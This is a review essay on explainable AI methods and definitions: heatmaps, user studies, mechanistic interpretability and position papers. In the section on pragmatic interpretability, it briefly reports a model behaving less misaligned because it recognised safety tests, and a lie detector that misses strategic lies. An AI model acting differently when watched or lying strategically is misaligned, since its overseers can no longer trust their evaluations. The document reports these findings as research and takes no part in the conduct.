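Developers often have a narrower question than "why did the model decide this?", such as whether it relies on a word it shouldn't. Suppose a sentiment classifier has learned to treat "sequel" as negative because most sequels in its training data had bad reviews. Seeing the word highlighted in several reviews is enough to make a developer suspicious, as it is with a star rating left in the text.

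Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that the field should give up its central ambition of explaining opaque models after the fact, but grant that its tools are useful for tasks such as debugging. There is some evidence for this use in language models. When a model made a mistake, masking about two of the highest-scoring input tokens, on average, was enough to turn it away from the wrong output. Tan and colleagues, who report this result, suggest that developers could use the heatmaps to decide which parts of a prompt to rewrite.

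This defence works only if the score matches the task. Chaszczewicz reviewed explanation methods for images, text and graphs, and concluded that none is reliable for every task. Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on tasks that include detecting a model's sensitivity to a suspicious feature. Deletion is the right test of whether "sequel" affected the decision on a single review, but it will miss the word if the review also contains "awful" and either word alone would be enough for the same decision.

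A developer who already suspects that a classifier relies on a certain word can test that suspicion on many texts at once. *UNMASK* (2026) looks at texts that contain such a cue but whose correct label is the opposite of the one the cue suggests. Suppose 200 favourable reviews contain "sequel" and the classifier calls 60 of them (30 per cent) negative, compared with 10 per cent of favourable reviews without the word. A standard statistical test can check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Reviews of sequels may differ from other reviews in more than that word, so *UNMASK* uses this comparison only to choose which cues to test further, on edited texts.

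Developers can use heatmaps to choose which words to examine in tests of this kind, and if a highlighted word turns out to be harmless, they have lost only the time it took to check. A judge or a patient who receives a single heatmap as the reason for a decision has no such check, so a misleading heatmap could do them more harm.

### Do highlights help people?

Accurate highlights might still be of little use to the people who see them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this in a controlled experiment with 200 participants. They used curves instead of text so that participants couldn't guess the answers from what they already knew. Each curve was a random zigzag with either a peak or a valley added at a random place. A simulated AI labelled the curve A for an added peak and B for an added valley. A heatmap marked the added peak or valley,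 which was hard to find otherwise because the zigzag had similar ones of its own.

Baer and colleagues randomly assigned participants to heatmaps that covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the right region. Participants predicted the AI's label for 20 curves, seeing the correct answer after each one, and then for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards, the researchers asked them what pattern the AI was using.

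| Overlap with the right region | Average accuracy (chance = 50%) | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants did clearly worse with heatmaps that were 70 or 55 per cent accurate than with perfect ones. The difference between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. But even with perfect heatmaps, many participants stayed near chance while others did very well, and fewer than a third could describe the rule. Some predicted the labels accurately but described the wrong pattern.

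Like a list of tokens, these heatmaps showed where the decisive feature was but not what the AI did with it. Participants had to work out for themselves that a peak meant A and a valley meant B. The rule was much simpler than anything a language model uses, but the participants were not developers, had only 20 practice trials, and could not run their own tests. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it measured only the value of accurate heatmaps compared with inaccurate ones.

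Studies with text do include that comparison, and their results are mostly discouraging. Arora et al. (2022), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, asked people to edit texts to lower a classifier's confidence. Participants saw highlights while they practised but not during the test. For a classifier based on BERT, popular highlighting methods helped no more than giving no explanation. Participants did better when they saw the overall word weights of a simple linear model that Arora et al. had trained to imitate BERT. The linear model only approximated BERT, but its weights described how words count in general, which is more useful for editing a new text than knowing which words mattered in an old one.

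In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick studied people who judged social media posts with advice from an unreliable model. They found that explanations that scored parts of the text did not help participants notice the model's mistakes.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared tokens with longer explanations, using a language model in place of human participants. They gave three open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in each pair about the same passage. They then gave GPT-5-mini a model's answer to the first question, with or without an explanation of that answer, and had it predict the model's answer to the second.

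| Explanation of the first answer | Change in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Most important token | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Explanation the model wrote after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Showing a single token gave almost no help here, and showing up to three helped very little. The test puts token explanations at a disadvantage, though, because the second question can concern a different part of the passage. Llama's step-by-step reasoning helped more. It improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 on average, so most of the benefit came from information about the passage and the questions rather than insight into Llama. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model making such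 predictions can bypass the explanation. The experiments with people are therefore better evidence, and they suggest that highlights alone seldom help people predict how a model will behave on a new text.

### What richer explanations add

An *interaction score* measures what two tokens do together beyond what they do separately. For "not good", it is

f(not good) − f(not) − f(good) + f(empty)

This gives −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2 for Model A and −1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 for Model B. The score separates the two models and shows how they differ, since only Model A treats "not good" as more than the sum of its words. Bastings and Filippova mention an extension of integrated gradients that computes scores for pairs of tokens. Sun describes such scores as a table with one entry per pair, and argues that connections between whole phrases represent a model's reasoning more naturally than isolated pairs.

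Researchers who use interaction scores still have to decide what it means for a token to be absent and how large a group of tokens to consider. A review of 50 tokens has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. A phrase such as "not very good" may need one score for all three words together, but few people could read a heatmap with thousands of entries.

A *counterfactual* explanation describes what the model would have done if the input had been changed in a specific way. Deleting "not" moves Model A's output from −1 to 1 and Model B's from −1 to 0. Such an explanation is easier to understand than a score, and anyone with access to the model can check it. The researcher has to specify which changes are allowed, because many edits would change the label of most texts, and some produce nonsense. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares several ways of generating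 altered questions and proposes a more controlled method.

Neither form necessarily shows how the model reaches its output. Suppose Model A exists in two versions. One counts the positive words and reverses the sign of the total if the text contains "not". The other gives each positive word 1 point and has memorised a penalty of −2 for the exact phrase "not good". Both versions give the same outputs for all four texts in the first table, so they have the same Shapley values, deletion scores and interaction scores. But the first version scores "not superb" as −1, and the second scores it as 1.

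An account of the internal computation could distinguish the two. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a *mechanistic explanation* as one that identifies a system's parts, how they affect each other, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Such an explanation must define what counts as a part, which in a network might be a single number, an attention head or a whole layer. Bastings and Filippova point to the DiffMask method as a step in this direction because it shows in which layer a model has identified the important inputs and where it stores that information.

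Showing that a part matters does not show what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but a bird with permanent damage to the same region recovers its song, so the immediate effect is a poor guide to what the region does. Similarly, when researchers disable an attention head in a network, later parts sometimes make up for some of the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. The paper recommends that researchers state which operation a part performs and derive predictions that differ from those of competing accounts. The phrase "not superb" provides such a test for the two versions of Model A.

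## Whether explanation research needs definitions before methods

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, argue that researchers usually build explanation methods without first stating what the methods should achieve, which makes the results hard to compare or build on. Lipton had complained ten years earlier that researchers left "interpretability" undefined. Moshkovitz and colleagues added a count of papers and a survey of people who use the methods.

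### A count of 617 papers

They took papers from three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, mostly from 2023 and 2024, although their breakdown also includes ICLR 2025. They searched the abstracts for words such as "interpretable" and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick out the papers that claimed to be mainly about explainability, which left 617. The model then answered 20 true-or-false questions about what each paper claimed. As a check, they repeated the process on 79 papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and 108 from ACL, a language processing conference.

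| What the paper claims to do | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| Give a formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| Test whether explanations are faithful | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| Run a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Show a concrete practical benefit in experiments | 76% | 85% | 86% |

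To check the language model's accuracy, Moshkovitz and colleagues picked 25 paper-question pairs at random and answered the questions by hand. They agreed with the model on 22 of the 25 (88 per cent). With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 96 per cent. Probably only one or two of the 25 questions were about definitions, so the check provides little support for the 11 per cent figure in particular.

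The wording of that question probably matters more than the model's mistakes. The question was about a "formal mathematical definition" of what interpretability or explainability entails, so a paper that defined its aim exactly but in prose would have counted as a no. The narrow definition that Bastings and Filippova drew from the attention studies is written in prose, so a paper that adopted it would probably have been among the 89 per cent. Yet Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend only that researchers specify what they are explaining and to whom, and accept that this need not be purely mathematical. More papers may therefore follow their advice than the figure suggests.

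Half of the 617 papers are also presented as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, whereas the criticism is aimed at post-hoc methods. The gap between 77 and 11 per cent is still wide enough to show that new methods are common and formal definitions rare, but it does not show that the missing definitions do harm. To show harm, someone would have to compare papers that define their aim with papers that don't, for instance by how often other people find the resulting methods useful.

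### What users of the methods reported

The survey covers 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, who had used post-hoc methods in a recent project. Of these, 24 (70.6 per cent) had used feature attribution, the family that includes token heatmaps, and between them they named 16 techniques. Eighteen chose a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented. Ten said that rigorous research supported their choice.

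Eight of the 34 respondents (23.5 per cent) had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct. Three of them were unsure, and the other five assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, those five treated plausibility as evidence of faithfulness. Fifteen respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

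Despite this, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer. The sample is also small enough that each person accounts for about three percentage points. The answers are hard to interpret too, because someone who cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one may not be able to tell whether an explanation helped.

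### The case for definitions first

Researchers can't tell whether an explanation method has failed unless its aim has been stated. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) criticize researchers for often designing an algorithm that produces importance scores and then treating its output as the definition of "importance". LIME, for example, was introduced without a definition of which features would be correct to highlight.

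They illustrate the danger with a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Healthy blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to correct for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's score is

pressure − 100 − 0.5 × age

A 60-year-old with a pressure of 150 and a 20-year-old with a pressure of 130 both score 20. For the older patient, gradient × input gives age an importance of −30, and setting the age to zero raises the score from 20 to 50. A doctor seeing this might conclude that older people are less likely to have the disease, which is false. Haufe and colleagues report that gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and common Shapley methods all give importance to variables of this kind. The methods then score well on common tests of faithfulness for doing so, because removing age makes the model's predictions worse.

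Haufe and colleagues therefore propose that a method should give a feature significant importance only if the feature is statistically associated with what the model is trying to predict. The −30 is a mistake by this standard but correct by the narrow definition, since the patient's age did lower this output by 30 points. The right standard depends on who is asking. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, while a physician may care whether those features have any biological relevance. This is the strongest reason to start with a definition, because researchers cannot settle which of these people a method should serve by improving the algorithm.

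A definition can also show that a problem is unsolvable before anyone spends years on it. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues on finding the smallest change a person could make to get a different decision, such as a loan approval. Stating the problem formally let Karimi's group prove that solving it in general requires complete knowledge of how the inputs cause one another, which is rarely available. They then designed methods that work with partial knowledge.

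Haufe and colleagues recommend starting with interviews or questionnaires about what users need to know. Researchers would then translate those needs into a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on data with known correct answers. But they concede that nobody can formally check whether the formal problem matches what the users wanted. Moshkovitz and colleagues give counterfactual explanations as an example of such a mismatch. These explanations have a precise objective, the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction, but can still be useless to a person who would have to become younger to make that change.

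Moshkovitz and colleagues also ask for less than their title suggests. They don't want researchers to stop developing methods, and they accept that a project can start from an application or a property such as robustness. In their view, a researcher can build the method first but cannot show that it works until someone has said what it is for.

### Can theory come later?

Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to several objections, including that if many existing methods are broken, it would be better to try new ones than to build a theory around them. They reply that foundations can consist of goals and tests for future methods and need not be theorems about current ones. The attention dispute supports this reply, since the question researchers asked about attention in 2019 is just as useful for judging its replacements.

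One objection to requiring definitions first is that methods in machine learning usually come before theory. Engineers built successful deep networks long before anyone could explain why they worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because everyone could see error rates fall, and that explainability has none. The difference is real, but it calls for a measure of success rather than a definition. Researchers improved image classifiers for years by counting mistakes on labelled photographs, without defining what it means to see.

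The labels, however, depended on people agreeing about what was in the photographs, and researchers often disagree about which explanation is right. Sun and colleagues could score heatmaps in their experiment with contradictory passages only because they had decided in advance which word a good heatmap should highlight. A benchmark therefore needs a definition of correctness, but only for its own task. Moshkovitz and colleagues call a general definition of explanation the "holy grail" and leave it as an open problem.

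Their reply to people who value quick empirical gains is weaker. They say that neglecting long-term work is shortsighted and that strong principles may eventually bring larger advances. This may be true, but they give no evidence, and their own survey found many satisfied users.

### The engineer who needs no definition

In *EIS II*, a post in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, Casper (2023) questions whether "interpretability" needs a definition at all. In an earlier draft, he counted any method as an interpretability tool if it helped people predict or describe something new about a system. He then stopped caring about any particular definition because he decided that the term was not important for an engineer.

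Casper's argument starts from a real failure in 2015, when a Google image service labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In his invented continuation, a researcher called Alice studies the network in great detail and publishes a hypothesis about the neurons responsible, with five types of evidence. When someone edits the network accordingly, it starts to label gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains few photographs of Black people. He suggests adding more and retraining, which mostly solves the problem.

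Casper concludes that engineers should judge Alice's method and Bob's by the same standard. Test scores, adversarial examples and observations about the data are useful if they help fix the model, whether or not anyone calls them interpretability. He quotes Krishnan's similar argument that focusing on interpretability can make people overlook other solutions.

The story illustrates Casper's point but proves little about how often the simple approach wins. One reader pointed out that Google's actual solution, at least until 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. Another compared new methods to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in almost every way but deserved some patience. Neither comment refutes Casper's main point, but that point depends on his story's assumption that everyone agrees the labels are wrong and agrees on what would count as fixing them. Alice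 and Bob can therefore tell whether they have succeeded without defining interpretability.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a research team that came to a similar view through experience. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They measured how accurately the features reproduced the original state and how few were needed, but they could not say what a lower error meant for understanding the model. They learned much more from predicting the results of practical tasks. For example, they predicted that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found that this was largely false.

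The team now chooses tasks whose results should indicate progress towards a larger goal. They say that this no longer counts as mechanistic interpretability and that "Semantics are unimportant here". One of their examples is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent because the model had become better at recognising tests. Although their understanding of the model was very incomplete, researchers at Anthropic were able to weaken this recognition by subtracting a vector from the model's internal states, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

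Both sides can cite the autoencoder work. The team lost time because it had no clear target, as Moshkovitz and colleagues would expect, and it recovered by choosing tasks, as Casper would advise. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that theory could have predicted the failure on unfamiliar data, because the training data did not determine which features should carry over. Success on a task can also be misleading. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss every strategic lie, because it only catches a model when the model writes something like "I should lie now".

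The pragmatic approach is established enough that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists it as one of six research orientations. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* falls between Casper and the advocates of definitions, arguing that the field mainly lacks evaluation criteria. It proposes grading research on how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of the submitted papers were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer.

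An engineer's approach works best when the explanation helps produce a result that people can observe separately, such as fewer wrong labels. It works less well when people need the explanation itself. For example, a lender that refuses someone credit owes them a notice of the reasons, and a lower error rate would not satisfy that duty. Somebody has to decide what the notice must contain, and that decision defines what counts as an explanation for this purpose.

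### Definitions proposed in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who do want a general definition have many to choose from. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 articles with user studies and compared their definitions, which often used words such as "user" and "understand". Definitions of "explanation" tended to focus on content, such as reasons and features, while definitions of "XAI" more often mentioned aims such as transparency and trust.

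Newer proposals disagree on substance as well as emphasis. The ones below come from *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025), *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, and *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026), which offers two versions.

| Source | Definition, in short | Does it require accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Merry and colleagues | An explanation represents a model in some language, for an audience and a purpose. | Not for an "explanation", but a model is "explainable" only if an accurate one exists. |
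| *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* | A model is interpretable if a user can correctly predict its outputs and can reason about models of its kind. | The user's predictions must be correct. |
| Leue and colleagues, first version | An explanation is information that contributes to a person's understanding of a matter, in a context and for a goal. | Not explicitly. |
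| Leue and colleagues, revised version | The information must also be provably correct and must contribute measurably. | Yes. |

*Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) takes causal reality as the standard for explanations. Explaining a model would then be a problem with right answers, like labelling photographs. This would settle whether a stated cause is true, but a person would still have to choose which of many true causes to report, as Miller's work on everyday explanation shows.

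Merry and colleagues are strictest about heatmaps. They require an explanation to include a hypothesis about what a part of the model does and evidence for it. Attention weights and importance scores are not hypotheses, so by themselves they are at most evidence. To turn a heatmap into an explanation, a researcher would have to add a claim, such as "this part of the classifier lowers the score whenever 'waste' appears", and test it. Merry and colleagues also require an account of how the parts combine. Knowing how a model calculates risk from age and from blood pressure does not reveal whether it adds the two risks or multiplies them.

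This is a useful discipline for anyone who draws heatmaps, but the full test would be hard to apply to a whole language model because it requires an explanation of every part and every combination of parts. Merry and colleagues apply it to PREDICT, a much simpler statistical model used clinically in New Zealand to estimate heart disease risk. They describe the test as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable.

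### Trying the definition on a heatmap

A heatmap doesn't supply everything that the definition by Leue and colleagues requires. Suppose a film website classifies the review "what a waste" as "negative", and the heatmap highlights "waste".

| Blank | A developer | The author of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The heatmap and the method behind its scores | The heatmap |
| Person | Someone who maintains the classifier | Someone who knows nothing about classifiers |
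| Matter | Which words this output depends on | Why the website filed the review there |
| Context | Can change words and run the classifier again | Sees only the website |
| Goal | Find words that should not matter | Decide whether to complain |

The same heatmap may be an explanation for one of these people and not for the other. It would not be an explanation for a developer who already knew that the classifier relies on "waste", but the review's author may learn from it why the review is in the wrong place, if it is. So nobody can say whether heatmaps in general are explanations under this definition until they have filled in its blanks. The standard is also low, because information only has to contribute to a person's understanding of the matter, whereas some of the earlier definitions that Leue and colleagues combined required it to make the person understand.

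Whether an unfaithful heatmap can pass depends on what "understanding" means. If nobody can understand something by believing a falsehood about it, a heatmap that wrongly highlights "waste" fails as an explanation of how the classifier reached its output. But Leue and colleagues define understanding as having certain abilities, such as comprehending how information is presented and interpreting its content. A developer could do both with a false heatmap, so it would pass under their definition.

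Even under the stricter view, a false heatmap can count as an explanation if it explains something other than the model's reasoning. The random highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system always misrepresent that reasoning, but they help users understand whether to believe the label.

The revised version seems to exclude such cases by requiring "provably correct" information. Leue and colleagues added this requirement after considering an ambulance driver who asks a traffic system how to cross a junction safely, where a false answer would be dangerous. They admit that an explanation does not strictly have to be correct, but consider false explanations undesirable.

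A heatmap can be judged correct only once someone states what its colours represent. Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the classifier gave "waste" an attention weight of 0.844, but the classifier may not have chosen "negative" because of that word. An attention heatmap could therefore meet a correctness requirement as a report of the weights and fail it as an account of the decision. Leue and colleagues believe that complete correctness is achievable because engineers can derive explanations from models of the system. This is plausible for their coffee machine and traffic lights, but the only complete model of a neural network may be the learned numbers that needed explaining.

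The word "measurably" creates a different difficulty, because a researcher would have to test a heatmap on suitable people before calling it an explanation. Most published heatmaps have not been tested this way, so they would not yet qualify.

### Beware of "explanations"

Even correct information that improves understanding can mislead. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) imagine a car maker that explains a crash of its self-driving car by pointing to poor roads and human error. Both contributed, so the explanation is correct, but it leaves out that the car was slow to brake.

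They argue more broadly that a good explanation depends on its purpose, its audience and the situation, so the problem of producing one is ill-defined. The same decision can also have several satisfactory explanations, which lets a company choose the most convenient. In one of their examples, a bank tells a rejected applicant to earn more, stay longer in a job and borrow less, but hides that being a man would have been enough for approval.

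Martens and colleagues list seven faults an explanation can have: it can be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, too revealing, unnecessary or cherry-picked. These faults can lead to wrong decisions, unfairness, manipulation, and leaks of private data or trade secrets. They can also discourage people from using a good system, or waste money. A card company that spent one cent explaining each of 100 million daily transactions would pay a million dollars a day, and most of the explanations would tell customers why it had not suspected fraud. The examples are largely invented, so they show that such harms are possible but not how common they are.

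Martens and colleagues suggest a general description of a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, meaning the person's picture of how something works. By that description alone, an explanation could count as good and still cause one of the harms they warn about. In their example, a doctor follows flawed advice because the explanation agrees with what the doctor already believes, although the AI model works differently. A definition based on fit therefore needs a separate requirement that the explanation be faithful to the AI model.

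They still want people from several disciplines to define the problem for each purpose, audience and context, which is close to what Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend. Until that happens, the people who receive explanations have to judge their quality themselves. Martens and colleagues would rather make developers responsible, by requiring them to disclose the risks of their explanations to regulators in advance.
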